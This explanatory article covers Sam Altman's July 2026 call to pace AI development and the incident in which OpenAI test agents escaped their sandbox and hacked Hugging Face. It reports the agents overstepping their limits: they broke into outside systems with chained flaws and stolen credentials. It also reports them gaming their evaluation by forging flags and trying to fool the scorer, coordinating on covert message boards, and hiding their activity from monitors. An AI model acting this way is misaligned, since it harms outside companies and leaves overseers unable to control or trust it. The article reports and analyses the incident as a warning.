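# Sam Altman's July 2026 suggestion that AI companies slow development

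## What Sam Altman said in July 2026

On July 28, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for what new AI systems can do. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code and AI models. On the day the interview came out, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development.

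OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the few frontier labs, companies that train frontier models. These are the most capable AI models at a given time. They increasingly work as agents, which use software tools over many steps to complete a task. For example, an agent might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Agents can also do harm with the programs they run, so developers test them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. Altman prefers the word "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping.

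### Two weeks in July

The interview came out twelve days after the first public notice of the break-in.

- July 16: Hugging Face announced that an outside party had gained unauthorised access to its production infrastructure, the systems behind its live service. An oversight letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar's office (2026) gives the date.
- July 21: OpenAI said that its own models had caused the incident while the company was testing their cyber capabilities. It called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*.
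- July 25: The podcast Relentless released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."
- July 28: The podcast Invest Like the Best released the interview with the pacing remark. The same day the employees published their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman did not sign it, as the news agency AFP noted in the report that appears in ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026).
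- July 29: Altman met lawmakers on Capitol Hill and took reporters' questions about the incident, the petition and regulation.

The singularity is a hypothetical moment when technology outgrows human intelligence and human control. Altman uses the term more mildly than most. In a June 2025 blog post recounted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he argued that the change would come gradually, with each new ability of AI systems soon becoming routine. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face break-in did not prove a singularity, since the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. In an interview on Relentless, released the Saturday before his Tuesday remark about pacing, Altman called the prospect of superintelligent AI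 "hugely positive, awesome for the world".

### The July 28 interview

The incident takes up only about three minutes of the interview, from 14:39 to 17:46 according to the Invest Like the Best episode page. The interview runs past fifty minutes and also covers OpenAI's plan to build a gigawatt of new computing capacity every week. News organisations quoted the passage slightly differently, so the exact wording of a few phrases is uncertain.

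Altman told the host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, that the break-in was "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident", according to Forkast. In AFP's report, carried by ARY News, he called it "the first sort of security incident that I felt very viscerally". He said he was "a little surprised" that more people had not reacted as he had. AFP pointed out that models had escaped their developers' control before, so part of what was new was Altman's reaction. That reaction helps explain why the subject came up that week, though in the quoted remarks he does not use it as an argument for slowing development.

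He then described a halt that OpenAI had already made. Nolan (2026), in *As the AI industry calls for help to “pace” AI development*, quotes him as saying "We paused training." Other outlets reported a narrower halt. AFP wrote that OpenAI had paused its testing, while Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported that it had stopped training the model that escaped. Nolan's direct quotation is the fullest, so it is the best evidence of Altman's words, but it is too short to establish what the company did. OpenAI gave a more exact account in August, saying that immediately after the incident it paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Inference means running a model to get output, not adjusting the model itself. Labs train agents in large part by letting them attempt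 tasks and rewarding the successes, so pausing these runs would delay some training as well as testing, which probably explains the conflicting reports.

Altman said the purpose of the halt was to work out how to secure OpenAI's sandboxes "in a world of multiple zero days being chained together". A zero day is a security flaw that a software product's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. An attacker can chain several together, using each to reach the next, to get through a series of barriers that would each have held against a single flaw. A pause for this reason would naturally end when the sandbox is secure again.

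In these reports, the reason to consider pacing is how fast AI capabilities are growing, so repairing OpenAI's sandboxes would not settle the question. The link between pacing and speed is clearest in AFP's French report, in Lecourrier.vn's *Sam Altman évoque un ralentissement volontaire du développement de l'IA* (2026), where Altman says that in the longer term there is the question of what to do if AI is now on a new rate of progress. A CNN report in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) also has him speaking of "long term questions" about that rate.

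His answer to it is one sentence, in which "we may have to" presents pacing as a possibility. It is unclear whether "we" means OpenAI, the labs together, or everyone, but AFP took him to mean the industry, and his later mention of "the frontier labs" supports that. The aim of pacing is "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". In computer security, hardening means making software and networks more resistant to attack, for example by repairing their flaws, and Altman applies the term to society as a whole. In AFP's text, society must harden around "some of these new capability levels", while CNN and Nolan both have "these new capability levels". AFP's wording suggests that only certain abilities call for extra time, with hacking the obvious candidate after that month's events, while the other wording is broader. Two missing words are too little to base an interpretation on, but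 they bear on how much of AI development he had in mind.

Altman attached two conditions to any pacing. It would have to happen "in a way that does not feel like regulatory capture for anyone". Regulatory capture occurs when rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain, as could happen if large labs backed safety requirements that only they could afford to meet. The pacing must also not "feel like collusion among the frontier labs", in which rivals secretly agree to hold back their products for their own benefit. Both conditions use the word "feel", so Altman was asking for an arrangement that is fair and that people would accept as fair.

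The conditions are hard to meet together. If the labs agree on a limit among themselves, it looks like collusion. They could ask the government to impose one, but they would almost have to help write it because they have the expertise, and that looks like regulatory capture. Altman did not say how to avoid both problems. "That's going to take some work, and it's important to get right," he said.

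Another of Altman's remarks shows whose motives he had in mind when he spoke of capture. *Сем Альтман прагне уповільнити темпи розвитку штучного інтелекту* ("Sam Altman seeks to slow the pace of AI development"), a Ukrainian article (Сизов, 2026), reports that he granted that much of the talk about safety has a real basis. But he said that much of it comes from people who want to concentrate power, perhaps without being fully aware of it. He feared a world in which real dangers become the reason for letting only a small group have AI, on the ground that nobody else understands it and that the group will decide well for everyone. Сизов reads this as a jab at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had signed the petition, though the quoted remark names nobody. Altman's position is harder to classify because he was raising the possibility of a slowdown while distrusting some of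 the people who most wanted one.

### His wording and the press's

Several phrases used in coverage of the interview are not Altman's. In its English summary, AFP wrote that developers might need to "voluntarily pump the brakes", but the published quotations don't include the word "voluntarily" or any mention of brakes. In its French summary, AFP wrote that the large AI companies might have to slow down voluntarily (*ralentir volontairement*) to give the whole computing ecosystem (*l'ensemble de l'écosystème informatique*) time to prepare. Altman's word was "society", which is much broader than computing.

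*Volontairement* is easy to mistranslate because it can mean "of one's own free will" or "on purpose". In the first sense, Altman would be proposing that companies slow down by choice or by agreement, with no legal duty to do so. In the second, he would be saying only that the slowdown is intentional, which leaves open whether a government orders it. AFP's English report used "voluntarily", so the agency evidently had the first sense in mind, but the quoted remarks do not establish which one Altman meant.

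The word "pace" is ambiguous, since a runner who paces a race may be holding the others back or pulling them along. AFP's French version of the key sentence removes the ambiguity by replacing "pace" with *ralentir* ("slow"). The Ukrainian article also uses "slow" in Altman's sentence, but it translates the petition's request for tools to "deliberately pace" the frontier with a word that means moving it forward. In English, ABC7 reported that Altman "suggested it may be time to slow down", although he had left the timing open. The headline that Ground News used as the title of its round-up of the coverage, *Sam Altman is ready to decelerate*, goes further still.

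### On Capitol Hill, July 29

Altman had come to Washington mainly to preview OpenAI's next family of models for senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) says the family is called Astra and that its capabilities were his first topic in meetings with the administration. Federal agencies faced an August 1 deadline for a framework for assessing models that companies chose to submit. When reporters asked whether and when OpenAI planned to release the new model, Altman replied, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about."

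According to Nolan, Altman told reporters that he agreed with many of the principles in the employees' petition and that OpenAI researchers had helped draft it. He also said the company had "permanently deactivated" the unreleased model that took part in the break-in. OpenAI had already described that model as a research prototype it never intended to release, so deactivating it did not by itself slow development of the models the company meant to sell.

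Accounts of what he said about legislation differ. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that he supports legislation to slow AI development, but this is a paraphrase that more detailed accounts do not support. PYMNTS, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that he was "certainly" in favour of legislation on AI cybersecurity guardrails but had not discussed specific proposals. Drawing on Politico, it also reports that he thought it important for the federal government to be able to test frontier models with new levels of capability, but did not commit himself to mandatory vetting. A law that requires companies to secure their sandboxes, or one that lets officials test models, would not necessarily slow development.

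The fullest account of who Altman thought should decide comes from Axios, which cites no one by name. Axios reported that he had talked with the White House about building the tools needed for pacing, so that the government could use them later if it had to. He reportedly wanted the government, acting through democratic processes, to control both the tools and the decisions, rather than any one company. This would partly meet his own conditions, since a limit set by an elected government looks less like a private bargain. It seems to conflict with Сизов's report that OpenAI resists government rules for AI models and prefers to have nominally independent bodies, set up by the labs, judge their safety. The two positions are compatible if Altman wanted the state to hold an emergency power and the industry to handle routine oversight, but he did not spell out such a division in the remarks quoted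 that week.

Altman also gave no date or length for a slowdown. He named no capability level or measurement that would trigger one, and he did not commit OpenAI to slowing down alone if its competitors kept going. The company's own statements were no more definite. In a post on X, which NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* reproduces, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", when AI might be speeding up the development of frontier models so much that the world would have to respond. In its later report on the break-in, OpenAI spoke of pacing capabilities when necessary to keep its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards ahead of the risks. A company can check its own systems against that standard, but it is much harder to establish whether society has hardened enough, and Altman did not say who would judge that.

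## The OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face and the search for other victims

The break-in that had struck Altman began as a routine safety test. OpenAI tests each model's hacking ability before release to decide what safeguards the public version needs. In July 2026 it was running a test named ExploitGym on several models, two of which took part in the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and the unreleased prototype that Altman later said the company had deactivated.

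In ExploitGym, a model is given a program with a known security flaw and must write working code that exploits it. If the code works, it reveals a hidden piece of text, called the flag, which the model submits as proof. In its first account of the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and run them without the filters that block such requests from customers, in order to measure the most they could do. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. The models' only outside access was through an internal service that fetched software packages for them to install.

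### Warnings from May to July

In a technical report of August 26, OpenAI traced the trouble back to May. On May 12, during a training run, an agent missing a file it needed left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it, although OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone. Others found such notes and left their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet.

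Around the end of May, an internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Then the agents' traffic overloaded the package service, which failed late on July 4. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The leaders handling the July 5 alarm did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered, although colleagues had seen agents doing so weeks before. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaws it knew of and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

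Within about a day, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw, one that nobody had known about.

### The break-in

On July 9 the agents took control of a program that an outside research project was running on rented cloud servers, and later used it as a base. On July 10 one agent found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had left exposed online, and posted them to a new message board. The agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Over the next two days they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other services, including the company's internal messaging. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

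Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI system, which reads security alerts and picks out the important ones. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and that the software it distributes was clean. It had logged more than 17,000 events. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions in the later count failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The customer data the agents reached was solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, according to the passage of Hugging Face's report in Axios'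 *Scoop* (2026).

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The attacking models had been running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which has published the model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards.

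### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face itself discovered the attack on its systems, and announced it without knowing whose models were responsible. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 21 OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of only part of the activity.

The alarm that led OpenAI to the answer came on July 19. It concerned OpenAI's own network, where agents had gone on to gain administrator control of a group of research machines. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20, twelve days after the agents regained internet access, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. They learned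 that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, named this as a favourite detail of the talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August.

On July 28 OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement was accurate, but it did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to the August report, on July 19 agents running on another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service. OpenAI says that the later stages of this model's training differed from Astra's and that it did not intend to release the model.

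### What the agents were after

The simple explanation given in July, that the agents guessed Hugging Face might hold the answers to ExploitGym and went to steal them, changed after a closer reading of their records. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Two of the researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, who exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%, so the prototype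 did nearly all of it.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, so they had little need for an answer key. But they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they spent much of their effort making a cheat look legitimate. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

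The version OpenAI was using did not have the check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some agents kept attacking for days after they had the right flag, though this did not improve their scores. Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

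### The search for other victims

On July 29 a reporter in Washington asked Altman whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems. "I mean there could be, yeah," he replied, according to Kanchwala's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. When asked whether the company was looking into those systems, he said "Thank you" and moved on.

OpenAI had given a fuller written answer the day before, in the July 28 update to its first post. It said that it was still reviewing its models' activity, and that during the Hugging Face incident the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. The models had also entered "a few accounts" during other tests. OpenAI did not name the services and said it would notify their owners directly.

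One affected company had already come forward. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider, as the second company the agents had hacked. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agents had broken into a customer's program, but said that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way". The customer had left open an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code. Hugging Face then corrected its report to say that Modal's infrastructure was intact. The program the agents broke into was running CyberGym, the related test, so they were still looking for help with their assignment.

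OpenAI's August report added an unnamed "Organization 1", where the agents had stored material in one user's account. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had harmed the service. This account and the program at Modal match OpenAI's earlier descriptions of the storage account and the relay, so they are probably two of the original four rather than new victims. The report also disclosed that on May 26, more than six weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's agents had used exposed credentials without authorisation to create a repository on Hugging Face during unrelated research. OpenAI found no connection between the two incidents.

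The next discoveries came from outside the company. On September 4 the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published a report on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before agents added roughly 17,000 posts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over about two months. The agents exchanged tips on how to cheat in tests and hide their activity from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround so that others could continue.

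OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company regarded the episode as misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. It considered this a type of misalignment it had already disclosed, and pointed out that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki, so it is unclear whether Altman knew about it on July 29.

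Days later, researchers identified at least 12 more websites that AI agents had reached, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The researchers inferred that these agents were a separate group that OpenAI had allowed to use the web. The agents had made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and left more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also picked up other people's access keys and used them to query an FBI website for public crime statistics, though the researchers stressed that the agents had not entered any private FBI database. OpenAI did not immediately answer Nolan's request for comment.

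As of early September, Hugging Face was the only outside company whose own production systems OpenAI's agents had demonstrably broken into, so these numbers should not be added into a total of hacked companies. The four accounts belonged to users of other services, and entering a user's account is much less serious than taking over the service. Agents used the wiki and the dozen websites without permission, in most of the described cases by posting where anyone could post. The 17,000 wiki posts are unrelated to the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log. The September findings mainly changed the understanding of how common the behaviour was and how much of it OpenAI would report unprompted.

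### The dispute over the cause

In its first post, OpenAI focused on the models' behaviour, writing that they had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. Others thought this account understated the company's responsibility. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that taking 17,600 actions does not make an AI rogue, and that one must distinguish what the models did from what the system around them permitted.

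Much in the later findings supports Dubach's view. OpenAI had let many research jobs share one set of credentials for the package service. It set tasks that may have been impossible, gave the agents very large budgets for working on them, and did not run its usual monitors on the test. Staff saw the warning signs, but the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These failures can be explained without any theory about what AI models are like. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to conceding the point in July when he told reporters that models were now capable in so many ways that one could lose track of any single ability.

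The transcripts help explain why the agents attacked, which the test's poor safeguards do not. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the group. In one chain of thought that OpenAI published, an agent describes an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then returns to its goal of finding a solution. The transcripts rule out, as a general explanation, Forlini's suggestion in July that the agents might not even have regarded their work as cheating. Some agents refused, but at the height of the attack more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly took part.

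OpenAI's review suggests that this behavior came from the prototype's training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, and the rewards made further cheating more likely. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high score. Attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the prototype. The company had also trained the model to persist and to collaborate, which are useful qualities in an agent with a legitimate task.

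So the models' training explains the attack, and OpenAI's poor security and slow response explain why it got as far as it did. But one of OpenAI's follow-up experiments makes these causes harder to separate. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the test conditions. This is reassuring about the products OpenAI sells, but less so about its research, where staff routinely run models without those protections.

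I would also be cautious about OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events.

The July attack was exceptional in scale but not in the kind of behaviour involved. Agents had been leaving each other messages and reaching forbidden parts of the internet since May, and the wiki posts appear to have come from different runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

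Most of the evidence about OpenAI's mistakes comes from OpenAI itself. Its admissions are credible because they are unflattering, but it may have made other mistakes that it has not disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. Their work therefore largely excluded the missed warnings in May and June, the later attack on OpenAI's network, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and did not see the company's report before it came out. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that a genuinely independent investigation was impossible on these terms.

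### Better containment or a slower pace

When a reporter asked on July 29 whether he would discuss slowing AI down with the Trump administration, Altman said that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" but that there was a need to pace development as models became more capable. The attack is much stronger evidence for better containment than for slowing the whole field, because OpenAI could have prevented it with precautions it already understood. The company could have stopped the test on June 27, or kept it off after July 5, without slowing the rest of its research. Separate credentials and working monitors would have made the attack harder or shorter, even with equally capable models.

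That argument has limits. OpenAI estimated that its monitors would have caught the agents in time, but it did so after the attack, when it already knew the pattern. Those monitors work largely by reading a model's chain of thought, and OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much that text can reveal about misbehaviour, as Nolan reported in the article on the German wiki. If each new model is better at finding flaws and harder to monitor, a company may need to hold back the next one until its safeguards have caught up. That would be a reason for that company to slow down at that point, but not necessarily for its competitors to do the same. A stronger sandbox also would not have protected the websites that agents reached in September's findings, because OpenAI had given those agents access to the web. Preventing such cases would require closer supervision or models that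 follow their instructions.

A lab's containment also protects outsiders only from that lab's own models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon, and some of their users will attack companies on purpose. Hugging Face would face that danger however well OpenAI guarded its tests. This is the incident's most direct bearing on Altman's argument about giving society time to harden, though it applies only to hacking and doesn't show how much time would be enough. By July 16, within days of the attack, Hugging Face had closed the two flaws that first let the agents in, but it learned of them from the attack.

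## The case for slowing down so that defences can catch up

Altman did not set out his case step by step, but his wish for "time for society to harden" implies an argument with three premises:

1. AI models are getting better at attacking software faster than people can repair it and prepare the institutions that depend on it.
2. Attackers can do serious harm while that gap lasts.
3. Slower AI development would narrow the gap, because repairs would continue while models gained attack skills more slowly.

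Therefore the AI industry may have to pace itself.

The argument is most persuasive when it concerns old software. Banks, hospitals and power grids run on code with flaws that went unnoticed for years because few people had the skill to find them. AI has made that skill widely available. But the supply of old flaws is finite, and each one stays fixed once everyone has installed the repair. Programmers keep adding new flaws, but they can use the same models to check new code before releasing it. If all this is right, the danger is greatest during a transition, and a delay of some months could prevent serious harm with only temporary drawbacks. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says it expects strong models to make software far safer in the end, but warns of an "interim period" in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly.

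### From a flaw to an installed repair

Fixing a security flaw in software takes five steps. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the people who maintain the program. The maintainers write a repair, called a patch, and distribute it in a new version. Then every organisation that uses the program has to install it. By custom, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if the maintainers finish early, until about 45 days after the patch comes out, so that users can update before attackers learn how the flaw works.

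The secrecy is imperfect because a patch reveals what it changes. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to find flaws by studying the patches that fix them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Organisations that install a patch late may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

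The first step is now the fast one. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On November 2 it gave these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
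| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, though some reports were too recent for a patch to be likely. Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck, and many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported.

Maintainers are overloaded too. By May, some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws then took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes the large majority, which still had no patch. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, argues in *Security Stagflation* that backlogs forced some programmes that pay for flaw reports to shut down, including the one run by curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Checking reports more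 carefully before sending them can spare maintainers some of this work. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Installing fixes takes weeks more. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys, covering flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had listed because attackers were already exploiting them. In 2025, 35% of the instances of these flaws were still open 28 days after the listing, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% had no near-term prospect of repair. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at nine days, but the number of instances had grown almost eightfold in four years, to 527 million. CIS, citing a report by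 the telecoms company Verizon, puts the average time to full repair at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier.

Abbasi suggests that repair may have a "speed of light", a limit on how fast any process that needs human approval can go. Qualys sells tools for automating repairs, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the backlog is evidence that repair has not kept up with discovery.

### How much harm the gap causes

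In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned about attacks that use advanced AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Gizmodo.

Evidence of harm so far is weaker. In Verizon's 2026 report, software flaws overtook stolen credentials as attackers' most common way in, for the first time in nearly 20 years of these reports. But Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, though they expected new models to make matters worse. Their finding supports the claim that slow repair is dangerous much more than it supports the claim that AI progress caused the rise.

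Most flaws are also never used in a known attack. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Defenders can therefore remove much of the danger by fixing the right 1 or 2% first, if they can identify them.

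This objection to Altman's argument is weaker than it looks, because victims do not notice or report every attack, so the true number is higher than the recorded one. Attackers may also have ignored many flaws because writing a working exploit took too long, and AI speeds up that work.

### What a delay buys

A hypothetical example shows how a delay could help. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. If the developer gives defenders the model 30 days before releasing it publicly, attackers who get it at release can find the 50 flaws that remain. If the head start is 90 days, they can find about 12.

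If defenders get the model only on release day, all 100 flaws will still be there, however long the delay, because defenders cannot patch flaws that nobody has found. They could still use the time for general precautions that limit the damage from unknown flaws, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

Counting flaws can make a short delay look more useful than it is, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of exploiting each remaining flaw. The chance of at least one success is 99% with 100 flaws, 92% with 50 and just under half with about 12. So although the first month closes the most flaws, the later months do more to reduce this attacker's chance of success.

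Real organisations make repairs less steadily than the ones in the example. In Abbasi's data they start faster, with 35% of instances still open after four weeks instead of about 52%, but the share then levels off at around 9%. More months would do little to reduce that remainder, which may include old equipment that nobody can easily update. The comparison also makes real organisations look faster than they are, because it covers only the last part of the process, and only for flaws that CISA had publicly marked as urgent. Judging by Anthropic's open-source figures, finding, checking and patching an unknown flaw takes much longer.

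A delay also helps only if defenders use it. In 2025 they repaired 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed those flaws, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share repaired early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Companies that are slow to patch flaws under active attack may do little with extra warning about flaws that attackers have yet to find. The case for a delay is therefore much stronger if the delay comes with money, staff and deadlines for repairs.

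### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had tried something close to the more hopeful version of the example three months before Altman's interview. On April 7, 2026, in an announcement also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of major companies and organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The software developer Simon Willison approved of the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to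 me* (2026).

The partners found flaws quickly. By May 22 Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as a weaker Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. Before the launch, Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers had patched it.

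Open-source repairs went much more slowly. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims it would not document. Anthropic's own update had already addressed part of this complaint by explaining that publishing details before users had installed patches would help attackers.

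The criticism continued into November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total but only 15 fixes. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner. The dashboard listed far more patches, 629. It is unfair to compare either number with all 37,966 findings, since nobody had checked most of them, but even 629 patches is few for seven months' work.

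Both totals leave out the flaws that companies find and fix in their own products, which may be the programme's main achievement. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German reply to VulnCheck, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches a flaw it has found in its own product, the repair does not appear in Anthropic's records. Companies can patch their own code quickly. Customers of a separate Anthropic security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process.

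The restricted release therefore gave well-staffed companies a head start and did much less for volunteer maintainers. It didn't slow the development of AI, since Anthropic kept building new models while it held back the finished one. If every developer could keep its strongest models away from attackers for long enough, the need for hardening would justify delaying releases but not necessarily slowing research.

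One company's head start ends when others catch up. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing and predicted, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Some might release them without safeguards, or publish the trained parameters, as Chinese labs often do. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools, but its programme then had only about 200 members. Slowing development across the industry would lengthen the head start, which is the best reason to think that strengthening defences requires a slowdown as well as careful release.

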